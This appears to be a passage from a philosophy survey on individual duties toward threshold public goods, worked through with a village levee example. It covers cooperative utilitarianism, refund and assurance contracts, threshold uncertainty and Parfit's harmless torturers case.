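Nefsky thinks that participation and fairness can give people further reasons to contribute once they can see how their contributions might help. She treats joining in a harm that will happen anyway as a separate problem. She feels that even the last of the thousand torturers has some moral reason not to turn up the current, whereas Spiekermann sees nothing wrong with doing so. Someone could agree with her about this and still see no reason to pay into a levee fund that is already full, since an objection to taking part in torture needn't imply any value in helping to build a levee.

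### A duty to organise

Sometimes a person's act changes nothing because someone else would step in, not because the act is too small. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, takes an example from Iris Marion Young's work on the clothing industry. A manufacturer that treated its workers better would lose business to a rival that treated its own workers worse, so the same harm would continue. Venkatesh suggests that the solution may have to be political and collective, which shifts attention from what each person should contribute to what people should do together.

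Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, works out what this would require of individuals. She considers harms, such as climate change, that arise from many people's uncoordinated acts. She takes a contractualist approach, testing moral principles by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject them in favour of a better alternative. She assumes that most people, but not all, will comply with whatever principle they adopt.

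A ban on every kind of act that sometimes adds up to serious harm would fail this test. For example, it would forbid well-off people from ever moving into a working-class area, because too many such moves can drive out the residents. Kahn then compares two narrower principles. One, which she draws from Parfit, requires restraint only from the smallest group that could prevent the harm. The other, based on Nefsky's account, requires restraint from everyone who could help by it while the harm is still in doubt.

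In her example, three chemicals are harmless separately but produce a deadly gas if they meet in a lake, and the gas kills six people. Twenty people release the first chemical, thirty the second and forty the third. Parfit's principle, as Kahn applies it, requires only the twenty to stop. That would save the six with the least total burden, but they would die if even one of the twenty didn't stop. It is also unfair to the twenty, who have done nothing the other seventy haven't. The Nefskyan principle requires all ninety to stop, so the six may survive even if some people ignore it. Kahn therefore prefers it, although it requires more restraint.

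Kahn thinks separate acts of restraint are a poor long-term solution, because people give things up without knowing whether enough others will do the same. A government can choose one scheme, share out the burdens and enforce it, which makes people more confident that their efforts won't be wasted. She therefore argues that individuals have a duty to help set up or reform a body that can do this, and then to monitor it. Kahn calls this a duty to collectivise, adapting an idea from the philosopher Stephanie Collins. It requires people to take steps towards acting together and to adjust those steps to what others do. The duty of restraint applies in the meantime, when serious harm is close and organising would take too long.

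Kahn's argument applies to people who would otherwise add to a harm, but the villagers don't cause the river to flood. Collins's original version fits the levee better, because it covers any morally pressing task that no existing body can do but that people could do by organising. On this version, a household may do nothing wrong by keeping its money when nobody else is paying, but it does wrong if it never tries to arrange a collection and ignores a neighbour who does. This fills a gap in the fairness view, on which nobody is at fault when nobody starts.

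One household in a village of ten can easily take the first step towards organising by calling a meeting. In a country of millions, signing a petition or joining a party is another small contribution to something that needs a great many people, so it is again unclear whether contributing achieves anything. Kahn thinks it realistic to expect enough people to join in over the long term. But unless a particular person's effort could help, it is unclear why she should be one of them. A duty to organise in large groups therefore needs support from Nefsky's account or the expected-value view.

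### Whether a crowd can have a duty

People naturally say that the village ought to build a levee, and both Cullity and Giubilini et al. derive individual shares from collective obligations of this kind. This makes sense if the village has a council, because the council can decide to build the levee and tell each household what to pay. It makes less sense for ten households that have never met, because a duty requires somebody to act, and an unorganized collection of people has no way to consider what is required or divide up the work.

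Kahn avoids the problem by giving duties only to individuals. The people in her cases have neither a shared way of making decisions nor a shared intention, so she asks each of them to help create a group that could act. On this account, saying that ten strangers ought to have saved a drowning man means that each ought to have done what would have got them working together, such as shouting for help or taking hold of a rope. Donald Regan's cooperative theory also places its requirements on individuals, each of whom should do their part in the best plan open to those willing to cooperate.

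This translation may lose something. If all ten strangers made a sincere effort and still got in each other's way, nobody failed in a duty, although the man drowned and ten people could easily have saved him. Kahn counts it as an advantage of her approach that it doesn't judge people by results that depended on others' cooperation. By the same reasoning, a household that calls a meeting nobody attends has done what it owed so far, and it needn't pay for a sixth of a levee.

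## The view that the duty depends on assurance that others will contribute

Some philosophers think that people must be willing to do their part in a worthwhile joint effort, but have to act on that willingness only when they have some assurance that enough others will act too. A household that calls a meeting nobody attends has shown that it is willing to pay its share, but it has no reason to think anyone else will, so on this view it has no further duty.

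Hobbes gave an early version of this view in *Leviathan* (1651). His laws of nature are the rules people need to follow to live in peace, such as keeping their agreements. One of them requires a man to "be willing, when others are so too" to give up part of his natural freedom. Hobbes held that everyone must always want the laws of nature to take effect, but needn't always act on them, because a man who kept all his promises where nobody else did would make himself a prey to others. But he also held that someone who has enough security that others will follow the rules, and still breaks them, is seeking war.

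Hobbes thought that people get assurance that others will contribute from a ruler with the power to punish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding points out that this replaces one free-rider problem with a more tolerable one, because people must pay for detection and punishment as well as for the good.

A household that is the only one to pay toward a levee loses only 1, so it isn't in the danger Hobbes had in mind. But threshold goods still suit his view, because a lone contribution achieves nothing. By contrast, someone who picks up litter alone leaves the park a little cleaner, so she has a reason to do it whether or not anyone joins her.

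Assurance removes an excuse for not contributing, but it isn't a reason to contribute. If nine payments are enough and nine households have certainly paid, the tenth has full assurance, but its payment would still be surplus. The view therefore needs an account of why people should contribute. Hobbes appealed to each person's interest in peace, while Donald Regan and Felix Pinkert appeal to the good that people can do together.

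### Whiff and Poof

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. Neither can influence what the other does. The value of the result depends on who pushes:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If Poof won't push, Whiff should not push either, because pushing alone would lower the value of the result from 6 to 0. The same goes for Poof if Whiff won't push. So when neither pushes, each has done the best he could given what the other did, yet together they get 6 when they could have had 10. If both push, each has also done the best he could. Regan concludes that when everyone chooses the act with the best consequences, the best joint result is possible but not guaranteed.

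The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that both should push, because two rational people of goodwill who know this about each other would act as if they had agreed on a plan. Regan accepts that in some sense it's obvious that they should. But a rule that requires each person to do whatever has the best consequences doesn't require both to push, because if Poof fails to push for any reason, the rule requires Whiff not to push either.

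Whiff may also be unsure whether Poof will push. If he thinks the chance is q, pushing is worth 10q on average and not pushing is worth 6(1 − q), so he should push only if q is more than 0.375. He needs that much confidence because pushing alone would destroy something worth 6. In the levee case, where a lone payment wastes only 1, an impartial household should pay even if it thinks each neighbour has only a 22 per cent chance of paying. Hobbes's condition is therefore much more plausible when acting alone does serious damage than when it wastes a small sum.

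Under Regan's remedy, each person should first find out who else is willing and able to cooperate, and then do his part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside it will do. In his summary, people ought to cooperate "with whoever else is co-operating". If Whiff and Poof are both willing, they must both push. The LessWrong post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that if Poof is unwilling and won't push, Whiff shouldn't push either, because that is Whiff's best remaining option.

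Suppose four households in the village are willing to cooperate. If the other six will keep their money whatever happens, the four should keep theirs too. If two of the other six are going to pay anyway, all four should pay, since that completes the levee. If eight households are willing, the best plan is for only six of them to pay, so they have to decide which six.

Another of Regan's examples shows why willing people need a plan as well as goodwill. The result is worth 3 if Whiff and Poof both push, 4 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. They are in the same position, so under a rule that required the same act from both, they would both push and get 3 instead of the 4 they would get if only one pushed.

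The remedy can also require people to abandon a joint effort. Regan describes a hundred people who can produce a benefit worth 50 if at least sixty take part, though each could produce 1 by doing something else. If fifty-nine are taking part and won't change their minds, the next person should join, because he gives up 1 and secures 50. But if all hundred are willing to cooperate, they should drop the project, since sixty of them would together give up 60 to get 50.

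The economist Roy Harrod had earlier suggested something similar, and Jonathan Harrison dismissed it as either circular or self-contradictory. It looks circular because whether Whiff should cooperate depends on whether Poof is a cooperator, which seems to depend on whether Poof would cooperate with Whiff. Regan argues at length that the idea is coherent, but admits that this is hard to prove. In practice, two people can get stuck this way if each waits to see what the other does.

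### Being ready to cooperate

Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, asks what we should say when people are unwilling to contribute and know this about each other. Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river, and each employs 100 workers. Waste from either factory is enough to kill the fish that support 100 people downstream. If both produce cleanly, all 300 people keep their livelihoods. If both pollute, only the 200 workers do. If only one produces cleanly, that factory goes out of business and the fish die anyway, so only the other factory's 100 workers keep their livelihoods.

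Each owner would pollute even if the other didn't, and each knows this about the other. If Ann produced cleanly, she would put her workers out of a job without saving the fish. The same is true of Ben. So neither does wrong under a theory that judges only the consequences of individual acts, although together they have needlessly deprived 100 people of their livelihoods. Pinkert thinks something must have gone wrong, but he doesn't fault Ann's act. A rule requiring her to produce cleanly whatever Ben does would be reckless.

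Pinkert locates the fault in what Ann would have done if Ben had acted differently. He holds that people must do the best act in their actual situation and must also be disposed to do the best act whatever the others chose. Ann fails the second requirement because she would have polluted even if Ben had produced cleanly. Pinkert describes this as a failure of virtue, because someone who properly cared about the workers and the fishing families would have been ready to help save them all.

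Suppose instead that Ann would have produced cleanly if Ben had. She still pollutes, to save her workers, but there is nothing wrong with her. Ben now acts wrongly even by the ordinary standard, because if he had produced cleanly, so would she. Pinkert's requirement can therefore distinguish between two people who do the same thing. In a village without a levee, it would likewise distinguish a household that was ready to pay if others would from one that was not.

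Pinkert proves that if people know all the relevant facts, and would still know them if others acted differently, no group that meets his requirement can fall short of its best joint result. We can see roughly why if the ten households decide in turn and each can see what the earlier ones did. Once five have paid, any household that is ready to cooperate will make the sixth payment if nobody else will. Once four have paid, the next household knows this, so it also knows that its payment won't be wasted. The same reasoning applies to each earlier household, back to the first. But meeting the requirement doesn't ensure that the cost is shared fairly, because the first four households can keep their money without making the village any worse off, as long as the last six are ready to pay.

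The proof doesn't cover people who choose at the same moment. If Ann has good reason to expect Ben to pollute, and can't see his choice before she makes hers, she can't be someone who would respond correctly whatever he did. She can only respond to what she expects. Pinkert accepts that both owners might then pollute without violating his requirement. If they can talk first, the requirement applies again, because each can offer to produce cleanly and see how the other replies. If they can't talk, he suggests asking why they were so pessimistic. Polluting is Ann's best choice if she thinks the chance that Ben will produce cleanly is a third or less. That estimate might be an honest mistake, or she might have been negligent in finding out about him.

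One practical objection to this approach, which Pinkert attributes to the philosopher Dale Jamieson, is that when a problem involves very many people, those who keep checking what others are doing tend to become cynical and find reasons to do nothing. Jamieson thinks they should simply reduce their own pollution. Pinkert replies that this is sensible advice when acting alone requires little sacrifice, as when someone drives a smaller car, but not when it would put a hundred people out of work.

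### What a refund changes

People can also get assurance from the rules for collecting contributions. A refund rule returns everyone's money if the contributions don't reach the threshold. This removes the main cost of wrongly expecting the neighbours to pay, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

In the levee case, a household's contribution still brings it an extra 5 if exactly five of the other nine contribute. But the household now pays its 1 only if five or more of them do, because otherwise it gets the money back. So a selfish household should contribute if

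5 × the chance that exactly five others contribute > the chance that five or more do.

In other words, it should divide its chance of being pivotal by the chance that the levee gets built if it contributes, and contribute if the answer is more than 0.2. As before, suppose each of the others contributes independently with probability p.

| p | Pivotal chance ÷ chance the levee gets built | Average gain from contributing, without a refund | Average gain, with a refund |
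|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | −0.92 | +0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | +0.23 | +0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.007 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

At p = 0.2, the levee will almost certainly not be built, but the refund would then return the household's money, so fear of losing it is no longer a reason not to contribute. If the levee is built, the household's contribution was probably needed. At p = 0.9, the refund makes almost no difference, because the levee will almost certainly be built and the household would still rather have it for free.

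With a refund, a selfish household gains by contributing if each of the others contributes with any probability p between 0 and about 0.69. Without one, it gains only if p is between 0.435 and 0.672. If all ten households contribute with probability 0.69, they build the levee about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent without a refund. This improvement is small, but refunds matter more in larger groups. Without a refund, the only self-interested policy that 23 households needing six contributions could all share was to give nothing. With a refund, each can contribute with probability 0.29, and they build the levee about 69 per cent of the time.

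A refund also changes the impartial calculation. At p = 0.2, an ordinary contribution makes the village worse off by 0.17 on average, while a refundable one makes it better off by about 0.72. So even on the expected-value view, a household is no longer excused just because its neighbours are unlikely to pay, as long as it thinks they might.

### Guarantees and bonuses

Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, obtained a stronger result for people who can give any amount. Suppose the levee costs 6, and the organiser returns all the money if offers total less. Any set of offers that adds up to exactly 6 is stable, as long as no household offers more than the 5 that the levee is worth to it. But everyone offering nothing is also stable.

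Bagnoli and Lipman set such failures aside by considering only choices that would still make sense if other players might make small mistakes. If a neighbour might offer more than he meant to, a household has a reason to offer something itself, since it gets the money back if the total is too low. List and Lucking-Riley (2002) report that all equilibria that pass this kind of test provide the good efficiently.

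This result assumes that the households know what the levee is worth to each other. Without that knowledge, they may try to get it cheaply. Barbieri and Malueg (2009), in *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, write a player's expected payoff under a refund rule as

(what the good is worth to her − what she offers) × the chance that the good is provided.

Suppose a household thinks the levee has a 90 per cent chance of success if it offers 1, and an 85 per cent chance if it offers 0.6. Offering 1 is worth 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, and offering 0.6 is worth 4.4 × 0.85 = 3.74, so the household offers 0.6. If everyone reasons like this, the offers can fall short even though the levee is worth far more than it costs. Barbieri and Malueg note that when people don't know each other's values but do know the threshold, some equilibria are always inefficient.

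An ordinary assurance contract commits people to pay only if enough of them sign. In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that an entrepreneur also pay a bonus to those who signed if too few others did. The entrepreneur makes a profit if the project goes ahead.

Suppose she offers the contract to six households and needs all of them. Each household that signs will pay 1.1 if all six sign and receive 0.1 otherwise. If the other five sign, a household gets 3.9 by signing and nothing by refusing. If any of the others refuses, it gets 0.1 by signing and nothing by refusing. So a household does better by signing whatever the others do, which makes signing a dominant strategy.

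The contract works less well if she offers it to all ten households and still needs only six. A household that expects six others to sign would rather refuse and get the levee free. The bonus still helps, because if nobody else signed, any household could sign alone and collect 0.1, so it is no longer stable for nobody to sign. The only stable outcomes in which each household makes a definite choice are the 210 in which exactly six sign, so the levee gets built and the other four households free ride.

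### Refunds in practice

Experiments broadly support the idea that refunds help people who are afraid of wasting their money. According to List and Lucking-Riley, Mark Bagnoli and Michael McKee confirmed in 1991 that groups with a refund rule provide threshold goods efficiently. But all of their experiments used a refund, so the results can't show how much of the success was due to it.

Other researchers compared groups with and without a refund if the threshold was not met. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989), in *The Assurance Problem in a Laboratory Market*, found that refunds raised contributions to a good that appeared only when contributions reached a set level and then grew as people gave more. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary Provision of Threshold Public Goods with Continuous Contributions*, found that a refund helped most when the threshold was high. This fits the idea that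 refunds work by reducing fear, since a higher threshold gives people more reason to worry that others won't give enough. But Dawes and colleagues found that a refund helped less than a rule that made everyone pay if the group succeeded. For their participants, at least, the hope of a free ride seems to have been a bigger obstacle than fear.

List and Lucking-Riley tested refunds outside the laboratory, in letters asking 3,000 households to give to a university's fundraising campaign. Promising to return the money if the campaign missed its target raised contributions by about 20 per cent. Announcing that the university already had 67 per cent of the target, instead of 10 per cent, raised them nearly sixfold. Showing people that most of the money had already been raised therefore had a much larger effect than protecting them against the campaign's failure, though they may also have taken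 the large initial sum as a sign that the project was a good one.

A refund doesn't deal with money collected above the target. Rondeau, Schulze and Poe (1999), in *Voluntary revelation of the demand for public goods*, tested a rule that returned everyone's money if the group missed the threshold and shared out any excess in proportion to what people had given. They found that people offered, in total, about as much as the good was worth to them. In the village, if all ten households paid 1, the rule would return 0.4 to each, and they would share the cost equally. A household would still save 0.6 by refusing, but it could no longer say that its payment would be wasted, because the money would reduce what its neighbours had to pay.

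### A duty to make a conditional commitment

These arrangements suggest an answer to the household that says it would gladly pay if others would, which is that it can commit itself to paying on that condition. From 2005 to 2015, the website PledgeBank let people publish promises of the form "I will do this, but only if a certain number of others do the same." A household could promise in this way to pay 1 if at least five others made the same promise.

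A household may have a duty to sign even where it has no duty to pay unconditionally, because signing costs so little if the others refuse. At p = 0.2, where p is now the chance that each neighbour signs, signing costs a household about 0.02 on average and brings its neighbours about 0.66. At p = 0.5, it costs 0.5 on average and brings them almost 10. People who think that expected value creates a duty only when the benefit is many times the cost can easily accept a duty to sign.

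The duty also applies when every household expects the others to do nothing. On the expected-value view, each may then keep its money, and under fairness nobody has a complaint until somebody has started. But all ten households could have signed without risk of wasting their money, and if they had, there would be a levee. Fear of waste therefore does not excuse a household that refused to sign.

Suppose, though, that a household knows for certain that nobody else will sign. Its signature would be as useless as a lone payment, and it isn't clear why it should owe a useless signature. Pinkert would answer that it must still be ready to cooperate. He also suggests a requirement to let others know of this readiness. His example is a weapons dealer who knows that if she doesn't sell to a warlord, others will. She could sign a contract not to sell that binds her only if a given number of other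 dealers sign too, or she could stop selling to show that she is willing. But Pinkert only sketches this requirement. He admits that it still needs a justification, and that it can conflict with doing good when the others have no interest in cooperating and the gesture would put people out of work. Signing takes almost no effort, so it's reasonable to expect a signature whenever there is some real chance that others will follow. Closing a factory as a signal would be much harder to justify.

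At the other extreme, when p = 0.9, a conditional commitment costs nearly as much as an unconditional one because the condition is almost certain to be met. Signing costs a household almost exactly 1 on average and benefits its neighbours by only about 0.3. Anyone who thinks this household ought to sign has to appeal to fairness or to a rebate that shares out the surplus.

### Conditions, checks and first moves

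Someone who doesn't want to contribute can also promise to do so only on a condition that is unlikely to be met. Suppose each of the nine other households has an 80 per cent chance of signing. A household that promises to pay if at least five others sign has a 98 per cent chance of having to pay, but that chance falls to 13 per cent if it insists on all nine. It can then still say it was willing to contribute and blame any neighbour who refused.

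Strict conditions can also undo other people's commitments. Suppose four households will pay only if at least five others do, while the other six will pay only if all nine others do. If all ten sign, everybody pays. If one refuses, the households that insisted on nine others need not pay. That leaves at most four households, each of which needed five others, so they need not pay either, and the village gets no levee even though nine of its ten households signed.

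A useful test of a condition for contributing is whether the public good requires it. The levee needs six payments, so the fear of waste justifies a household in making its payment conditional on five others, but no more. A household that sincerely thinks everyone should share the cost might insist on all nine others, but it could instead ask for a rebate that reduces its payment as more neighbours join. One refusal would then not stop the levee.

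The wording of a condition also matters. Two neighbours who each promise to pay if the other pays will keep their promises if both pay, but also if neither does. This is a practical form of the circularity that worried Harrison. A contract can avoid it by making payment conditional on signatures, as Pinkert's dealer does. Once enough people have signed, each of them owes the payment whether or not the others have paid.

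The village also has to be able to rely on the signatures. If exactly six households have signed, each has a selfish reason to pay, because it would otherwise lose a levee worth 5 to save 1. If eight have signed, any of them might keep its money and hope the rest pay. So extra signatures protect the village against a few defaults, but they also make defaulting more tempting. Collecting the money in advance solves this if everyone trusts whoever holds it. Contributing in advance is harder to arrange when people contribute by refraining from something, as Pinkert's factory owners would. They can't hand over a year of clean production in advance, so each needs a way to find out whether the other is still polluting.

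Conditional contracts make it safer to sign first, but if everyone can see the list of signatures, a household still has reason to wait in case six others sign without it. Once five have signed, only one more signature is needed, and each of the remaining five households may hope that another will provide it. The village can prevent this by setting a deadline and keeping the list secret until then, though it would also lose the encouragement that early signatures provide.

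Sometimes a household ought to go first without a guarantee that others will follow. Suppose none of its neighbours will consider a contract, but five of them might pay if they saw somebody else do it. The household would give up 1 for a chance at a levee worth 50 to the village, which would cost the neighbours a further 5. On the impartial test, it should pay if this would raise the chance of getting the levee by more than about 2 percentage points, while a selfish household would need an increase of more than 20 points.

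## Whether it matters if the threshold is sharp, graded or unknown

In the levee example so far, exactly six payments have been needed, and every household has known this. Few real projects have a threshold that is both exact and known to everyone involved. People tend to say that the others have no clear threshold, which can mean three different things.

If each payment raises the bank a little, and each bit of extra height keeps out a little more water, the benefit is graded. If the bank fails completely unless it is higher than this spring's flood, the threshold is sharp, but nobody can tell where it lies until the flood comes. If the village wants a bank that makes it "reasonably safe", there may be no exact height at which the village becomes so. An entry on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a distinction that separates the last two cases. Some questions have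 an answer that we lack the means to find, while others, such as the smallest number of grains that make a heap, are incomplete in themselves, so no inquiry could settle them.

### An unknown threshold works like a graded one

Suppose the levee is equally likely to need any number of payments from one to ten. Each payment then raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, so three payments give a 30 per cent chance and four give 40 per cent. The levee is worth 5 to each household, so a payment that costs a household 1 brings an average of 0.5 to that household and 5 to the whole village.

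These averages match those in the levee problem without a threshold, where every payment raised the bank by an amount worth 0.5 to each household, so this is also a prisoner's dilemma. In general, a payment's average value is the value of the good multiplied by the chance that the threshold is exactly one more than the number of other payments. If the possible thresholds are spread over a range, the expected benefit rises in steps as the number of payments increases across that range.

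Uncertainty has therefore removed the selfish reason to contribute. When the levee was known to need exactly six payments, a selfish household would gain by making the sixth, but now it never gains by paying, however many others pay. The impartial reason no longer depends on how many others are likely to pay, as it did with a known threshold of six. A payment is now worth 5 to the village whether none of the others pay or all nine do.

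An unknown threshold resembles a graded benefit only before the threshold is revealed. If seven households pay and the levee turns out to have required only four payments, no single payment made any difference, and the three households that refused did no damage. If the benefit had been graded, each refusal would have slightly reduced everyone's protection from flooding. The village can also pay a surveyor to find an unknown threshold. If exactly the right number of households then paid, the levee would cost 5.5 on average instead of 10, so the survey would be worth up to 4.5. It would also restore the selfish reason to contribute, because each payment would again be necessary to build the levee.

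### How much uncertainty self-interest can survive

A little uncertainty does much less damage. Suppose the surveyor can say only that the levee needs five, six or seven payments, each with equal chance. If four, five or six other households pay, one more payment has a 1-in-3 chance of completing the levee. That chance is worth about 1.67 to the household paying, more than the 1 it costs. Exactly seven payments is a stable outcome, because anyone who pulled out would lose 1.67 on average to save 1, and an eighth payment would achieve nothing. It is still stable for nobody to pay.

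If the number of payments the levee needs is equally likely to be any of m consecutive numbers, a payment within that range is worth 5/m on average to the household that makes it. This is more than 1 only if m is less than five. The range gets wider with each step in the table.

| Payments the levee might need | Average benefit of a payment in that range to the household | To the village | Stable numbers of payments |
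|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 50 | 0 or 6 |
| 5 to 7 | 1.67 | 16.7 | 0 or 7 |
| 4 to 8 | 1 | 10 | 0, or any number from 4 to 8 |
| 3 to 9 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

With five possible values, a household is indifferent between paying and not paying, and with more than five it does not pay. The village still gains from each payment in the range as long as there are fewer than 50 possible values. If the levee might need anywhere from one to 40 payments, all ten households paying would have only a 1-in-4 chance of success, but each payment would still be worth 1.25 to the village.

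More uncertainty can therefore raise contributions and then, past a certain point, wipe them out. McBride (2010), in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, gives an example with five people, each of whom can contribute at a cost of 0.3 times what the good is worth to them. If the threshold is certainly three, three people contribute in the best equilibrium. If it could equally well be two, three or four, four people do. If it could be anything from one to five, nobody does. When contributing costs only 0.15 times the good's value, the numbers go from three to four to five, and when it costs 0.45 times the value, even the first increase in uncertainty stops everyone from contributing. Spreading out the possible thresholds makes high ones more likely, so people whose contributions would have been surplus now have some chance of being pivotal. But it also makes each particular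 threshold less likely, and only a valuable good is worth contributing to for a small chance of being pivotal. (McBride's own experiment supported this prediction only weakly.)

The possible thresholds need not be equally likely. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that six payments are enough, and a 10 per cent chance each that the levee needs seven, eight or nine. Selfish households can settle on six payments, because a seventh would bring its giver an expected benefit of only 0.5. The levee then has a 30 per cent chance of failing, although a seventh, eighth and ninth payment would each have had an expected benefit of 5 to the village. *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride 2004) shows that selfish people stop contributing too soon whenever the chance that the next contribution is needed is too small to repay the contributor but large enough to repay the group.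 In the village, this is any chance between 2 and 20 per cent.

An unknown threshold makes it harder for a seventh household to call its payment surplus. The household needs to know both that six others have paid and that six payments are enough. If it thinks there is even a 3 per cent chance that the levee needs a seventh, its payment has an expected value of 1.5 to the village and costs 1.

### The harmless torturers

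All these payments had some chance of completing the levee. Some philosophers think that in some collective efforts a single contribution has no chance of making a difference that matters, because its effect is too slight for anyone to feel. The standard example is Parfit's torturers, each of whom can increase the current through a victim only by an amount too small to feel. In the version Kagan (2011) discusses, each torturer controls one of a thousand switches. The victim feels no pain when all the switches are off and is in agony when they are all on.

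If this is possible, the expected-value view gives no reason against flipping a switch. A one-in-a-thousand chance of causing agony would be a strong reason not to, but here the chance seems to be zero. We could answer, as Parfit did, that each switch does a harm too small to perceive. Kagan finds this hard to accept when the only harm is pain, since pain is bad because of how it feels.

But ignoring such small effects has odd results. In an early version of the water-cart case, Parfit (1981) supposes that if each donor carried a pint to one wounded man, much of the water would evaporate on the way. If the donors use the cart, none evaporates and every man gets more, but each pint gives each man only a drop. If a drop counts for nothing, every donor who uses the cart wastes their pint, even though the cart is the better way to deliver the water.

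Kagan grants that the torturers would be a serious problem for consequentialism, but he argues that the case can't exist. If asked whether he is in pain when no switches are on, the victim says no. If no single switch changes how he feels, he must give the same answer with one switch on, then with two, and so on up to a thousand. But with a thousand switches on, he says yes. So at least one switch must change how he feels.

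The change may be easy to miss. Kagan suggests that at some point one more switch might lead the victim to report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. Or the victim might be unable to tell 66 switches from 67 when he compares them directly, yet find that 66 feels just like none and 67 doesn't. If some switches make a difference, each torturer has some chance of controlling one of them, so the case is like buying a chicken, where each purchase has a small chance of making a difference.

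In *No Free Lunch*, Barnett sets out two objections that Nefsky made to this argument. One is that, although the victim's answers must change at some point, a change in what he says needn't reflect a change in what he feels. Hedden adds that his answers might respond to something else, such as damage to his tissues.

We could instead leave out the answers and argue directly from the pain. If no switch makes it worse, it can't be worse at the end than at the start. Nefsky objects that this argument has the form of the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains with grains of wheat. One grain is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems to follow that no number of grains is a heap. Few people conclude from this that some particular grain makes the heap. Likewise, Nefsky thinks Kagan can't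 simply assume that some particular switch makes the pain worse.

Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees with Kagan that there is a threshold but thinks this isn't enough for Kagan's argument. Gunnemyr holds that the best theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in every case of this kind. One of these theories says that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. Another, supervaluationism, counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the boundary. It is then true that some pile is the first heap, because every acceptable boundary produces one, but it isn't true of any particular pile that it is the first. These theories don't show that anyone could perceive the threshold. If only perceptible differences matter morally, a torturer could cross it without doing any harm that matters morally.

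Hedden rejects the assumption that only perceptible differences matter. An animal might feel different levels of pain without being able to compare them, yet it would surely matter whether its pain was slight or intense. He also thinks the direct argument is sound if stated carefully. "Exactly as painful as" works like "exactly as tall as". If one state is exactly as painful as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is exactly as painful as the third. So if every switch left the pain exactly the same, a thousand switches would too. We are tempted to say that neighbouring states are equally painful only because they are *almost* equally painful.

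### A staircase in the desert

Barnett looks for an argument that doesn't add up a series of small steps in one person's pain. He imagines 10,000 thirsty travellers on a staircase of 10,000 steps, one on each step. The canteen on the first step holds one drop, the second holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. Just before they drink, the traveller at the bottom suggests that she go to the top and everyone else move down one step. Each of the others would lose a single drop, and she would gain almost a pint.

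If one drop never affects anybody's suffering, this helps her and hurts no one, so total suffering should fall. But there is still one traveller on each step, with the same canteens, so if the travellers are all alike, moving them can't have reduced their suffering. Barnett concludes that a drop must sometimes make a difference, and that each donor therefore has an ordinary reason to add her pint.

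Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, strengthen the argument by pointing out that the travellers could go on making such moves until they were all back where they had started. Every move would have reduced the total suffering, yet the total would be the same as before. They also note that someone who insists that drops don't matter could reply that a group can suffer more although none of its members does. A committee, they suggest, can become more confused without any one member becoming more confused.

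They rule out this response with a case of two people. Suppose it takes at least 100 drops to make a difference to anyone, and Dee and Ed have 500 each. First, Dee gets 100 more and Ed loses 99. Dee suffers less and Ed suffers no more, so things have improved. Then Ed gets 100 more and Dee loses 99, which is another improvement. Each now has 501 drops, so the two improvements have given them only one extra drop each, which was supposed to make no difference. It is hard to see how anyone could accept this, even someone who thinks that large groups can suffer in ways their members don't.

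### When no step makes things worse

These arguments leave room for a series in which each step is neither better nor worse than the one before, nor exactly as good. Hedden compares a job in philosophy with one in journalism. Perhaps neither is better, and adding $100 to the philosopher's salary may not change that. But the extra $100 does make the philosophy job better than it was, so the two original jobs can't have been exactly equally good. Philosophers call such options "on a par".

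Hedden changes the torture machine to make use of this. Each switch makes the victim's pain one unit more intense, but also changes it from throbbing to burning, or back again. Suppose that burning pain of one intensity is on a par with throbbing pain one unit stronger or weaker. Then flipping any one switch doesn't make things worse, whichever others are flipped, but flipping a thousand turns almost no pain into agony. Hedden thinks climate change might have this structure, because a small increase in emissions leaves some people and animals better off and others worse off, and there may be no exact way to weigh these effects.

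Ordinary expected value can't be applied here, because it requires a number for each outcome. Hedden turns to a rule called Prospectism. We consider every way of assigning numbers to the outcomes that gives the better outcome a higher number whenever one is definitely better. An act is permissible only if, under at least one of these assignments, no alternative has a higher expected value.

Suppose you control one of the thousand switches and think that anywhere from 0 to 999 other people will flip theirs, with each number equally likely. If you flip yours, every total from 1 to 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. If you don't, every total from 0 to 999 does. The totals from 1 to 999 are equally likely either way, so the only difference is that flipping the switch carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of agony, while leaving it alone carries the same chance of almost no pain. Almost no pain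 is definitely better, so every way of assigning the numbers favours leaving the switch alone, and Prospectism forbids you to flip it.

This means an act can be wrong even if you know it won't make the outcome worse. Hedden admits this is counterintuitive, and he doesn't claim to have shown that Prospectism is true. Under a rival principle from Miriam Schoenfield, you may choose either of two options if neither can bring about more value than the other.

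Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, gives a reason to doubt the torturer's defence without settling which of its assumptions is wrong. His example uses a discomfort machine with levels from 0 to 1,000 and two lotteries, each with a thousand tickets. The first lottery gives the victim a random level from 1 to 1,000, and the second a random level from 0 to 999. We can pair the tickets so that the first lottery always gives one level more than the second. If no level is worse than the one below it, and an act that is sure not to make someone worse off is always permissible, then it is permissible to give the victim the first lottery rather than the second. But the first lottery replaces a chance of no discomfort with an equal chance of horrible discomfort, so it is plainly worse for him and nobody should choose it.

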